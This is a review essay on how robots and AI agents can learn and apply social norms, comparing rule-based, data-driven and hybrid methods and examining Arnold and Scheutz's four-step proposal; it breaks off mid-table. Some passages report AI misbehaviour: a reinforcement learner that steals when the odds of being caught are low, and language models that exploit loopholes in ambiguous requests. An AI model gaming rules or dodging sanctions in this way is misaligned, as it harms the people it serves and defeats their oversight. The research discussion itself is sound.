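# Combining common-sense inference with data-driven learning to give machines normative competence

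## What norms demand of a machine, and two ways to meet the demand

Norms are a community's shared standards for what people must, may or must not do in a given kind of situation. Some are laws, such as the requirement to stop at a red light, but most are not, and nobody has written down how close to stand to a stranger or when to lower one's voice. Robots and software agents that act among people have to find out which norms hold, notice when a norm applies or lapses, and act on it. To give them this ability, some researchers write norms as explicit rules that a program can reason from, while others have a program learn from examples of what people do, say and approve of. A smaller group has discussed combining the two approaches since at least 2005.

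The red-light rule shows how much a norm leaves to the judgment of the person following it. The rule is to stop at red and wait for green. Suppose a driver comes to a junction at two in the morning and the light stays red for six minutes. The rule doesn't cover this, but most drivers would work out that the signal has probably failed, perhaps because the sensor in the road missed the car, since signals usually change every minute or two. They would also know that the light is there to keep crossing traffic apart, and at this hour there is no crossing traffic. So the driver creeps forward, looks both ways and crosses as if at a stop sign.

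The same driver knows that this reasoning does not apply at a railway crossing with a stuck barrier, where a train may come too fast to see in time, and that being late for work does not turn a working light into a broken one. A police officer who waves the car through settles the matter, and the local law on faulty signals, which differs from place to place, may settle it too. A horn from behind probably means "go on" after six minutes, but only impatience after ten seconds. Almost all of this is common-sense inference rather than knowledge of traffic rules. Common-sense inference means drawing conclusions about everyday situations, purposes and other minds from general knowledge, in steps that the driver could state if asked.

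### What a norm is

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm precisely enough to build on. A norm is an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand of one another that they follow it. A submission draft of the paper explains that "instruction" can also mean one that people give themselves.

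A norm's prevalence is how commonly people follow it, and its demand is how far the community requires it. Plenty of people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do, so this is a widespread preference and not a norm. Queuing to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Prevalence and demand usually rise together, since people tend to do what others insist on. But a community may go on demanding something that fewer and fewer of its members do, and almost everyone may follow a norm that is only weakly demanded because they benefit from following it.

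A norm context is the kind of situation in which a set of norms applies, such as a library, a junction, or someone asking for directions. Deontic status is whether an action is obligatory, permitted or prohibited in that context. A sanction is a response, such as a frown or a fine, that marks behaviour as a violation. Malle and colleagues deliberately leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm because a community might have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce.

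Complying with a norm also takes more than matching behaviour. An agent represents a norm only if it knows that others follow the instruction and demand that it be followed, and it complies only if it tries to follow the instruction for those reasons. A car that brakes at red lights because braking earned it points in training does not comply with a norm in this sense, even if it stops at the right lights.

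### Representing, activating and learning norms

Malle and colleagues infer from this definition that a machine must store norms in some form. The simplest form is a conditional, $C_j \rightarrow \mathbb{D}(A_k)$, meaning that if context $C_j$ holds, then action $A_k$ has the deontic status $\mathbb{D}$. Because the ordinary logical conditional represents duties poorly, they also offer $\mathbb{D}(A_k, C_j)$, a direct relation between an action and a context. For example, an ordinary conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so on a beach every rule about libraries would hold, including absurd ones.

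English has terms for different degrees of demand, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in preliminary research people largely agreed on their order. So $\mathbb{D}$ takes a value between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (obligatory), with 0.5 for what is optional. An earlier proposal by Malle adds prevalence as a confidence interval around that value. Using prevalence this way looks like the weakest part of the formalism, because widespread speeding does not make anyone unsure whether the speed limit is in force.

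The machine then has to use the stored norms in planning. Obligations generate goals, which are prioritized by the obligations' demand. Permissions leave current goals unchanged, and prohibitions stop any plan that would violate them. Checking every possible plan against every norm would take too much computation, so the paper suggests starting with the obligations that apply in the present context and asking a person when a goal matches none of them. When norms conflict, the machine compares their demand and looks for the least serious violation. A driver stopped at the red light has to do something similar when an ambulance comes up behind.

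None of this helps unless the machine can identify its context. When the same researchers asked people what one ought to do in scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms collected applied to only one scene. The most common norm for a scene had a prevalence of 94% and the eighth most common 21%, though these figures appear to be the share of participants who named a norm, not the share who follow it. If norms are this specific to context, a machine that misidentifies its context will apply almost entirely the wrong norms.

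Malle and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the mistake. The machine can gather features (the room, the hour, who is present and in what role) until one context becomes likely, and then activate that context's norms. Or it can let single features activate single norms without classifying the whole scene, so that a speaker at a podium activates the norm of silence. The machine can also use each method to check the other, since a few activated norms narrow down the context and the context predicts further norms. Malle and colleagues suppose that the norms of a context form a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones around it, but concede that little is known about how human norm networks are organised. In 2019 they judged that machines could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what, in which role and where. That judgement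 predates the models that now process images and text together.

Learning is what they call the greatest challenge, and they sort the evidence for a norm into four kinds:

- Explicit instruction is the most direct, but signs are rare and people seldom spell a norm out.
- Patterns of behaviour tell a newcomer in a cafeteria whether to clear the table, though they cannot by themselves separate a norm from a shared desire or habit.
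- Consequences help with that separation. Everyone at an ice-cream stand would rather be served at once, so waiting in line costs each of them something, and a cost that everybody bears points to a norm.
- Approval and disapproval complete the list, and disapproval carries most of the information. Nobody gets praised for standing in line.

To use consequences, a machine must work out what an observed person wanted and what they gave up, which already requires a good deal of common-sense inference. It must also estimate prevalence and demand separately. The designer supplies a starting value for prevalence, and the machine revises it by watching people and asking them. It would estimate demand by combining how consistently people comply, how forcefully they urge one another to comply, and how harshly they respond to violators.

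### Competence as reading a community

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) define normative competence as the computational ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust future actions to match. Their essay, *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Knight First Amendment Institute), starts from sanctions, which Malle and colleagues left out of their definition.

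The definition rests on a theory that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. According to the theory, order arises when members of a group punish the same behaviours, which they can do because a common source classifies behaviours as punishable or not. The source may be a court, a council, or custom that shows only in what people do and believe. Punishment includes mockery, criticism and refusing to do business as well as fines. This process produces norms, so they change as it changes, and a fixed list of them becomes outdated. A competent agent therefore has to predict how the relevant source would classify an action and how likely punishment is, and adjust its behaviour as it acts.

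The hard part is attributing a sanction to a particular act. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often sanction without explanation, by silence, avoidance or withdrawn cooperation. A driver who hears a horn has to decide which act it was aimed at, and whether it marks a violation at all. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a new care-home worker who must learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when the television channel may be changed and how people line up for snacks. It also widens the definition of normative competence slightly to include learning which behaviour in others to sanction.

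The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Hadfield and colleagues count as evidence both sanctions and the tempting behaviours that people reliably avoid, which is close to the argument from the ice-cream queue. An agent that learned only from sanctions would miss a norm that nobody has ever broken. They also borrow Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer who asks whether an act deserves blame, whether or not anyone is there to give it. By that standard, a honked horn does not by itself establish that someone deserves blame. An agent that predicts punishment well could still use that skill to break norms where punishment is unlikely. Hadfield and colleagues use a separate term, normative compliance, for the willingness to keep to a community's rules.

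A working definition of normative competence that covers both accounts is the ability to find out which norms hold in a community, tell when they apply, act on them and adjust to sanctions.

### Writing the rules down

In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen recalled that he began by asking whether an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. He and Wendell Wallach later called this the top-down approach. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) describes it as using a comprehensive theory, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, to define the control architecture that evaluates a course of action. Everyday norms don't need a comprehensive theory, and most work in the rule tradition encodes more local standards, but in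 both cases people state the standard and the machine derives what to do.

The usual notation treats deontic statuses as operators on actions. $O(a)$ means that $a$ is obligatory, $P(a)$ that it is permitted and $F(a)$ that it is prohibited. The three are connected: to prohibit an action is to oblige people to refrain from it, so $F(a)$ equals $O(\neg a)$, and an action is permitted when there is no duty to refrain, so $P(a)$ equals $\neg O(\neg a)$. The broken light then needs two rules and a ranking:

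$$r_1:\ \text{red} \Rightarrow O(\text{wait})$$

$$r_2:\ \text{red and faulty} \Rightarrow P(\text{cross with care}), \qquad r_2 > r_1$$

Here $r_1$ is a defeasible rule, which means it holds by default but gives way to exceptions or stronger rules. Given only "red", the program concludes that the car must wait. Given "red" and "faulty", both rules apply but their conclusions conflict, so the program follows $r_2$, which ranks higher. Unlike classical logic, defeasible reasoning allows a new fact to remove an old conclusion. Withdrawing conclusions in this way is much of what people do when they notice an exception.

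This approach is attractive because anyone can read the rules, trace a decision back to them and change one without touching the rest. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) shows how developers now work this way. They list the robot's capabilities and identify those that raise a normative issue. A camera, for example, raises the issue of privacy for users and bystanders. They then translate each abstract principle into a "proxy", a concrete stand-in that at least one of the robot's capabilities can support, and write the resulting rules in a formal language. This process can reveal that the robot lacks a capability it needs. In the paper's worked example, the developers add a check that the user assents before the robot calls for support.

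The standard complaint about rules is that they are brittle and incomplete. Someone has to define a "faulty" traffic light for the program, including whether it takes three minutes of red or six, and whether a dark light counts. Railway crossings need their own rule, and police officers need another that overrides all the rest. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. They say that either kind yields a "bounded morality", with which the machine behaves inoffensively only in situations its designers foresaw. This may be enough for some machines. An article on Wallach's work in Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot caregiver with little autonomy, whose designers can anticipate a patient refusing medication and program the response.

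The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that for an agent working in a wider range of situations, the gap cannot be closed even in principle, because no principal can foresee every situation in which the agent will act for them. People fill such gaps with norms and laws, but those have gaps too.

### Letting the machine learn

Data-driven learning fits a statistical model to examples, demonstrations or feedback instead of relying on hand-written rules. It belongs to what Wallach calls bottom-up approaches, which also include simulated evolution and schemes modelled on child development. In these approaches, the machine has to discover the standard. Five methods matter most for norms.

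- Supervised learning from judgements starts with people who label described situations, say as "fine", "rude" or "wrong". The model adjusts until it reproduces their labels, and then assigns labels to situations nobody has judged.
- In reinforcement learning the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and revises its policy, the mapping from its situation to its action, so as to collect more. Approval and disapproval can serve as the reward. Malle and colleagues object that nobody wants a robot to learn manners by trial and error among real people, and that a realistic simulated society may be as hard to build as the norms themselves.
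- Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. The learner watches someone act and infers the reward that this person seems to pursue, in order to imitate or assist them.
- Learning from human feedback, the usual way to tune a chatbot, asks people which of two outputs they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions then act as the reward in reinforcement learning.
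- Language models learn to predict the next word across vast amounts of text, and absorb along the way much of what people have written about proper conduct. A user can simply ask one whether to drive on at a broken light and get a sensible reply, although in NormGym the best model finished its task without violating an unfamiliar norm in only 55.3% of test episodes.

Learning can handle vague terms such as "faulty", which rules handle worst. Nobody has to define the term, because a model trained on enough junctions, or on enough text about them, will treat a light that stays red for six minutes much as it treats one that stays red for seven. But the model is opaque and depends on its data. Malle and colleagues object that most such learners acquire no representation of a norm. They learn that an action is "best" in a given situation, but not whether a norm, a habit or physical convenience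 makes it so. Without represented norms, they cannot detect when two norms conflict, let alone explain to a surprised bystander how they resolved the conflict.

This complaint dates from 2019 and applies less neatly to language models, which can produce fluent statements of norms, though the stated norm may not be what produced the model's action. Language models also still depend on data. Wynn and colleagues argue that norms vary too much between groups, and change too quickly, for knowledge from training to keep up. They also argue that learning from human feedback aligns a model with individuals or averages over them, whereas a norm belongs to a group. SCAI's *Question 6*, a 2023 paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, adds that feedback that works well for shaping text completions may not work for shaping an agent's actions in the world. This was a prediction, and agents have changed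 a great deal since.

### The case for joining them

A third option came to be called "hybrid." In 2005, *Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, compared the three strategies and discussed the different criteria of success that suit each. Wallach's account two years later suggests why a designer might want both principles and learning. Principles set a standard in advance, but they conflict, and calculating consequences can go on without end. Skills learned from experience fit together well, but learning is slow and it is unclear what goal to set for it. He notes that engineers already combine top-down analysis with bottom-up assembly when they build complex machines. Allen and colleagues caution those who hope to raise a machine like a child that the process is not that reliable even with children.

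This argued for trying the approach but had no working system behind it. Malle and colleagues built on the argument to recommend the design they consider "safest and most effective". The robot starts with legal, moral and social norms that researchers have identified for its role, then updates them from instruction, observation and disapproval, and asks for advice when needed. They grant that some of its teachers will try to corrupt it, but trust the rest of the community to compensate.

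Their proposal does not specify the machine's internal design. A single network could start from given norms and keep learning, yet have no identifiable part that reasons. In the stricter sense, a hybrid system combines a learned part with a reasoner that applies explicit rules or an explicit probabilistic model, and each part does work that the other does not. Even these systems differ greatly in what they learn, what they infer, and what passes between the two parts.

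At the junction, a learned model might recognise from the camera that the light has failed, and a reasoner might infer from $r_2$ that the car may cross. If the model passes the reasoner only the word "faulty", the reasoner will treat a 60% guess as certain.

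## The proposal to learn the spirit of a norm in four steps

A machine can store the right rule for the right context and still apply it in a way that makes bystanders roll their eyes. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human-robot interaction at Tufts University, treat this as the main difficulty for machines that learn norms in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), published in AI Magazine. Scheutz also co-wrote the 2019 paper that defined norms by prevalence and demand. The 2023 article argues that norm learning has to combine common-sense inference with data-driven learning, rather than rely on behaviour alone, and outlines a plan for a learner that would do this. It reports no system or experiment.

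### Letter and spirit

Someone leaves a plate of cookies in an office under a sign that reads "Take One", and colleagues take one each. The person who put the plate out then carries it off with everything left on it, and can still claim not to have taken more than one cookie. A customer unloads twelve giant cases of bottles at a supermarket checkout for twelve items or fewer. Both people have followed the rule as written but annoyed everyone around them.

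These people disregard what Arnold and Scheutz call the spirit of a norm, the unstated purposes and limits that people use to work out how the norm applies in new circumstances. The checkout limit exists to keep a queue moving, and everyone in the queue knows it. A delivery robot missed the spirit of a norm in the same way when it stopped on a kerb ramp for a traffic light and blocked a wheelchair user.

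People who understand the spirit of a norm also know when to set it aside. An ambulance crew that enters a library to treat a patient may speak as loudly as it needs to. If the crew then carries the patient out through an office and a bookstore, people there stand aside and hold back their own requests, even though nobody has made a rule for this case. An electrician in the utility room who is halfway through a critical repair should carry on, because that work is also urgent and concerns safety. While the emergency lasts, the library, the office and the bookstore form a single norm context. A machine that identifies the room and then looks up its norms, one of the two procedures Malle and colleagues describe, would get this wrong.

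People also respond differently to someone who misses the spirit of a norm. Breaking the letter of a norm brings a reprimand or a fine. Suppose a moderator asks a frequent interrupter to stop talking so that someone else can finish, and the interrupter then refuses to speak for the rest of the meeting, even when invited. Nobody will reprimand him for talking, but they will shake their heads and trust him a little less. A machine that learns from sanctions gets much less information from this reaction, since a shaken head could refer to almost anything he did.

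The article describes the spirit of a norm as a set of presuppositions, as something that mediates between prevalence and demand, and as a concept that holds a family of similar cases together. These descriptions don't form a single definition, and the examples are clearer than any of them. The article's claim that no earlier proposal had considered the problem looks a little strong, since *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) starts from a similar tension between respecting norms and departing from them when blind obedience would make things worse.

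The examples also mix failing to grasp the spirit of a norm with grasping it and exploiting the wording anyway. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) studies the second failure, in which people follow someone's words while dodging what that person wanted. Parents in the survey reported such behaviour in children from about the age of five or six. A child can only do this on purpose by working out what the parent wanted, and the colleague with the dish probably understands the sign too. A machine with the first problem needs to learn more, but more learning of the same kind won't fix the second.

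### What behaviour alone leaves open

In the article, Arnold and Scheutz mainly criticize inverse reinforcement learning, which some AI researchers had proposed as a route to "value alignment". They argue that it aligns dispositions at best. The machine becomes inclined to do what people do in the situations where it observed them, without learning which of those things they had to do.

Their reasoning runs as follows, for an action $A$ and a context $C$.

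- Suppose the learner sees people do $A$ in $C$. The action may be obligatory, or it may be optional and simply the most rewarding thing to do. It may even be prohibited, if the people who did it went unpunished, because then the learner has no sign that a violation took place.
- Suppose the learner never sees $A$ in $C$. The action may be prohibited, or it may be permitted and not worth anyone's while.

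This is an underdetermination argument, because the same record of behaviour fits several deontic statuses and so cannot establish which one is correct. The difference matters because an agent loses some reward if it fails to pick the best action, but may break the law if it fails to meet an obligation.

An earlier paper shows how an unpunished violation can teach the wrong lesson. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a toy shop in which an agent can buy a trinket or walk out with it. In their sample figures the trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and a caught shoplifter incurs a penalty of 100. If $p$ is the probability that the shop catches a thief, and if one ignores a small charge for time spent in the shop, stealing is the better choice when

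$$60 - 100p > 60 - 30, \quad\text{that is, when } p < 0.3.$$

An ordinary reinforcement learner will discover this and steal. A second machine that infers rewards by watching the first will learn to shoplift too. Arnold and colleagues concede that this is a problem for any method of learning morality by observation. They object to inverse reinforcement learning in particular because its opacity makes the lesson hard to correct afterwards, for example by talking to the machine.

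According to the 2023 article, it matters whether a machine thinks of theft as prohibited or as unprofitable, even if it never steals, because the difference shows up in new situations. For example, a distracted pedestrian steps in front of a truck, and the machine could push him clear. It has never seen anyone push a person in this context, because pushing people is generally wrong, so its learned reward gives it no reason to act and it stands still. Adding a reward for such rescues might help in some cases, but the machine would then also push an actor out of the way during the filming of a stunt.

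The truck example depends on how the designer describes the world to the learner. If the reward includes a term for injuries to other people, the machine has a reason to push even if it has never seen a push. Arnold and Scheutz respond that such a term will typically be missing and it is unclear how far along a chain of consequences it should reach. This is a fair worry about simple reward functions, but it concerns the choice of features, not whether behaviour can reveal what is prohibited.

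Norms that depend on the past cause another difficulty, and here there is an experiment. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a robot that should care for a patient only while the patient consents. The patient signals consent or withdraws it now and then, each with a probability of 10% at any step, and the robot has to remember the latest signal. They wrote the norm in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Half of it reads:

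$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{consent given} \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\ \text{care given})\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{consent withdrawn}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". So once the patient consents, the robot must give care at each following step until the patient withdraws consent. The other half requires the robot to withhold care after a withdrawal until the patient consents again.

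Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the best action depends only on the current state. In this simulation, the current state contains a signal only at the moment the patient gives it. Over 500 trials, the robot that learned this way chose the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps, a range centred on the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The researchers more or less guaranteed this result by leaving the patient's current wishes out of the state. They anticipate the reply that a designer should simply include them, and answer that a designer who knows which piece of history to record already knows most of the norm. If the state recorded the whole history instead, the machine would never encounter the same state twice, so it could not generalise. Kasenberg and colleagues allow that a neural network with a memory might learn what to keep, though people might not be able to interpret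 what it had learned.

Their own method searches for a temporal-logic formula that fits the observed behaviour. They say it could in principle find the consent norm but would take a long time, and they report no run in which it found the norm. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in one family of methods, but not that their own method overcomes it.

### Human feedback as a remedy

Learning from human feedback was a more obvious alternative by 2023. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a version for norms, in which a language model writes out many situations and people compare possible actions in each. Arnold and Scheutz expect this to improve a machine's behaviour, but only in small steps.

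They doubt that anyone could collect enough comparisons. It is unclear whether conveying "wait for your turn" or "show her some respect" would take a hundred, a thousand, or more. Generating situations is easy, but nobody knows which ones people would have to judge to cover a broad norm. Comparisons also carry little information when both actions are equally bad. If people give each action a moral score instead, they may disagree too much for a clear preference to emerge. The deepest problem, in their view, is that conflicts between norms often have no single right answer. People settle them by interpreting the circumstances and arguing from principles, and a label that records only which action someone prefers leaves out that reasoning.

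These judgements date from 2023, and the one about quantity has held up least well. It was posed as a rhetorical question, with no measurement behind it. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about turns and respect before it gets any feedback, so the comparisons don't have to teach those ideas from scratch. *Alignment is proven tractable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a child who asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to. The language model inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents. This is a single anecdote, but it is hard to explain as literal rule-following.

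But understanding does not guarantee good conduct. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested models on ambiguous user requests that conflicted with the developer's standing system instructions. The models selectively misread the requests in favour of those instructions. This looks more like the colleague with the dish than the robot on the kerb ramp.

The objection about conflicts has held up better, since collecting more feedback does not create agreement among people who disagree.

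### The four steps

Arnold and Scheutz propose to replace the usual two phases, in which a machine learns a reward and then a policy, with four learning problems:

1. how states of the environment relate to norm contexts;
2. which norms apply in each context, written explicitly in a formal language with a clearly defined meaning;
3. which consistent subset of the applicable norms to follow;
4. which actions best achieve the machine's goals while respecting that subset.

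In symbols, the machine goes from a state to an action through three intermediate results:

$$s \rightarrow C \rightarrow N_C \rightarrow N^{*} \rightarrow a, \qquad N^{*} \subseteq N_C$$

where $s$ is the state, $C$ the norm context, $N_C$ the set of applicable norms, $N^{*}$ the consistent subset and $a$ the action. The learning need not happen in this order and can overlap. The intermediate results are there so that a person can ask which norm the machine acted on, dispute it and change it. A policy learned from rewards maps $s$ straight to $a$ and gives the person nothing to dispute except the action.

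Their worked example is a stranger asking for directions.

**Recognising the context.** People ask for directions at the entrance of a mall, in a parking lot, in a hotel lobby and over the phone. These places have no useful physical feature in common, so a program that looks for certain surroundings, clothes or ages will fail. The cases are alike in a more abstract way, since one agent wants to know how to get somewhere and another may be able to say. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that the machine store a detailed description of the first such encounter and relax it as later ones differ. For example, it would remove the hotel desk from the description once somebody asks in a parking lot. Or the machine could ask a person what counts as asking for directions and learn from a single definition.

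Asking seems better than dropping details, which works only if all the cases share some feature. The article calls norm contexts "cluster concepts", whose instances can overlap in many ways without any one feature common to them all. Both methods need common-sense inference early on, because the machine can't directly observe that a person "wants to know" something and has to infer it from a question or a puzzled look at a map.

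**Writing down the norm.** The simple version of the rule is that if the situation is one of asking for directions, one agent asks the way to a place and another knows it, then the second ought to tell the first. Arnold and Scheutz refine this with a clause that limits it to normal contexts. In the notation of the traffic-light rules, for an asker $x$, a responder $y$ and a place $z$, it becomes:

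$$\text{asks}(x, y, z) \wedge \text{knows}(y, z) \wedge \text{normal}(C) \Rightarrow O(y \text{ tells } x \text{ the way to } z)$$

The clause covers many exceptions. The responder may be in a rush or sitting in a theatre where talking aloud is not allowed. The stranger may be asking the way to the responder's own house, or may be a robber looking for the way out of the mall. Further norms govern how to answer. The responder should tell the truth, admit to being unsure and check that the stranger has understood. It should write the directions down for someone who is hard of hearing, and might walk a child to the place if it is close. It does not have to get into the stranger's car, and it may give up on someone who keeps repeating the question without listening.

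Most of what Arnold and Scheutz mean by the spirit of the norm is contained in the word "normal". A reasoner can use the clause only if it has some other way to determine whether the present case is normal, and for a case that nobody listed, that is the original problem. The clause does at least confine the problem to one place, where a designer could add a learned classifier or a program that reasons about the norm's purpose.

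**Choosing a consistent subset.** The duty to give directions has to coexist with general norms such as "don't lie" and "don't hurt a person". If a stranger asks the way to the home of the responder's partner, the norms of helping strangers and protecting privacy conflict. The machine has to drop the duty to answer, but it keeps the norm against lying, so it doesn't invent an address. In an emergency, sending one more person towards a crowded exit may add to the crush, so it may be best to wait before giving directions.

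The article gives no procedure for choosing the subset. Its examples also blur the line between an exception to a norm and a conflict between norms. It lists the robber as an exception, although that case involves a conflict with the law. It lists a person who opens with "Hey jerk" as a conflict, although rudeness could equally be said to make the context abnormal. A designer would have to decide how to classify such cases, because handling an exception means lengthening the rule, while handling a conflict means ranking the norms.

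**Choosing the action.** Reinforcement learning can then find which of the remaining options works best. For example, the machine may point or speak, and may recommend the shortest route or the easiest to remember. The 2017 paper shows the principle on a grid of nine squares with two goals. A norm forbids the nearer goal, and the learner heads for the other one even if the forbidden goal carries the higher reward.

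Arnold and Scheutz say that researchers know how to solve the problem of choosing the action, but that the other three problems are open challenges, with some progress on learning explicit norms. Choosing the action has still turned out to need work. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) lists defects in one earlier method for making reinforcement learners obey norms, including the need for trial-and-error tuning and for retraining whenever a norm changes.

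One gap in the plan is that none of its four steps produces a statement of what a norm is for. The machine ends up with contexts, rules, a subset and an action, and Arnold and Scheutz seem to expect the purpose to show in how well these fit new cases. But people in the bookstore stand aside for the stretcher because they know why the library's rule of silence gave way, and a machine with no record of that reason would have to learn about bookstores separately.

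The article also lets the machine represent contexts and norms as natural-language embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Embeddings would make it much easier to match a new situation to an old one. But nobody can read a norm from a list of numbers or correct one clause of it, and Arnold and Scheutz wanted explicit norms so that people could do both.

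### How far the argument reaches

The underdetermination argument holds for a learner whose only data are pairs of situations and actions. Records of praise and blame help somewhat, but they don't show why a norm applied in one case and not in another. In places Arnold and Scheutz limit their conclusion to data of this kind. Elsewhere they write that purely data-driven systems cannot capture the conceptual basis of a norm's spirit. This much stronger claim does not follow, because data can contain more than behaviour.

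One way to learn norms is from people who state them. A learner that hears "you mustn't do that here, the baby is asleep" learns both that the action is prohibited and why. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a system that learns from statements like this, about both what people do and what they should do.

A learner can also infer more from behaviour once it has an independent idea of what people want, as in the ice-cream queue that Malle and colleagues describe. The 2023 argument omits this source of evidence, although Scheutz co-wrote both papers. A learner can also give each candidate norm a probability and revise it with every observation, as in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024). The agents in that paper comply with the norms they learn but do not reason about what those norms are for.

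The underdetermination argument barely applies to language models, whose training text is full of stated norms, so the case for adding a reasoner to them needs a different argument. Arnold and Scheutz offer one based on accountability. They imagine a manager who tells a supermarket's cleaning robot, "Clean another aisle, this one is not safe." The robot has never encountered the kind of spill in that aisle and has no time to experiment, so it needs a concept of safety that the manager's words can affect, and it must keep its general duty to clean. Scheutz and Little extend Malle and colleagues' complaint about missing norm representations to every form of reinforcement learning.

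A language model can clearly process the manager's sentence, but it is harder to establish whether the correction will last. The question has become practical. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz says that companies are exploring the use of language models to generate robots' action sequences, and argues that the problem of making such machines behave should be called "norm alignment".

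### Bad arguments and bad norms

If a robot can follow reasons for setting a norm aside, people will sometimes give it bad ones. Arnold and Scheutz recall a 1957 paper in which Sykes and Matza described five ways that delinquents justify breaking norms. People may say, for example, that nobody was hurt or that they served a higher priority. A hospital robot that enforces distancing rules would encounter such excuses daily, and the ability that lets it make way for a real emergency would also let a visitor fool it with a made-up one.

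They respond by proposing to restrict what the robot can reason about and to make the restriction plain to everyone. A supermarket robot should not weigh medical arguments, even if a doctor treating a customer on the floor has to. Larger purposes should be able to override a norm, but rationalisations should not. They leave open how to build a robot that can tell the two apart and that doesn't invite appeals beyond its limits.

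They add that a robot without norms is just as vulnerable to error, deception and ill will. That seems hasty, since a robot that listens to nobody cannot be argued out of anything. Their better point is that explicit norms let people find and criticise the judgement that went wrong.

A year earlier, Arnold and Scheutz had doubted that even a hybrid machine would be enough by itself. *Extended Norms* (2022) proposes that robots and the people around them decide together what a norm requires, by exchanging information and revising plans. This suits a hospital, where a nurse is usually nearby, better than a delivery robot alone on a pavement.

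Coggins and Steinert objected in 2023 to the whole aim of making robots comply with norms. They argued that norms can preserve outdated or oppressive practices and marginalise people who lack the influence to change them, so robots that obey current norms may hold back changes that a society needs. One of their cases is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately dislike a norm but follow it because each believes the others approve. A robot that learns by watching this group will pick up the norm, and its obedience will make the norm look more popular than it is.

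Arnold and Scheutz answer the critique briefly and admit that it deserves a fuller response. They point out that efforts to change a society also rely on norms, and that a robot that interacts with people can hardly ignore them. Both points are true, but they are reasons to have norms of some kind, and the objection is mostly about which norms a robot will end up with. Nothing in the four steps would lead a machine to reject a norm because it is unjust. The search for a consistent subset removes norms that conflict, but oppressive norms can be consistent with one another.

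*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* concedes the same weakness in its own system, which cannot critically assess the norms it is taught. Olson argues that a learner with no moral standard of its own depends on luck to get good teachers, and proposes giving it some basic moral norms that it would keep regardless of what anyone told it.

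## Learning norms from what people say and checking them against moral axioms

When a librarian tells a newcomer "you should not talk in the library" and someone else says that talking is fine, the newcomer has to decide how far to trust each of them. Researchers at Tufts and Brown universities, and later at Northwestern, have worked on programs that treat each such response or statement as evidence about a norm. The Northwestern researchers then added a few moral principles that no amount of testimony can overturn.

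### Norms with an interval attached

In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues proposed that a machine attach two numbers between 0 and 1 to every norm. The lower number is how strongly the evidence supports the norm. The upper number is 1 minus the support for its opposite, which is how plausible the norm remains. In their example, the rule against yelling in a library gets [0.9, 1] and the rule against talking gets [0.3, 0.6]. The middle of the interval is an estimate of whether the norm holds, and a wider interval means more evidence is missing.

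To test the idea, they showed 360 participants photographs of everyday scenes and asked some of them whether each of 14 actions was permitted there. Half the actions came from an earlier group's lists of what one may do in that scene, and half from the lists for other scenes. Participants accepted 97% of the scene's own actions but only 66% of those from other scenes. They then gave the program 30 participants' answers about six actions in a library and six on a jogging path. The program's intervals narrowed around the share of people who had said yes, even for actions such as running that people judged differently in the two places.

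Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, made the task harder by having two simulated agents move from a library into a boardroom. One agent always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the door and counted what it observed there towards both rooms. Of the people surveyed, 42% had said that talking was permitted in the library, and all had said it was permitted in the boardroom. For talking in the library, the agent that knew its context estimated an interval of [0.27, 0.64], while the confused agent estimated [0.57, 0.78]. The confused agent's interval was narrower because it had used more observations, but it did not contain the true figure of 0.42. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the machine has plenty of evidence, some of which may come from the wrong room.

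Both tests used survey answers instead of observed behaviour, which made the problem easier because a participant who answers "yes, this is permitted" has already stated a norm. In the field, Sarathy and colleagues would count a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing the duty to be quiet, though she may simply have nothing to say. Arnold and Scheutz later raised this ambiguity as an objection to learning from behaviour.

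### From a sentence to a structured norm

Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus, computer scientists at Northwestern, avoided the ambiguity by starting from what people say. The system they describe in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* stores each norm as a frame, a record with named slots. The librarian's sentence would fill three of the four:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | talking |
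| Context | library |
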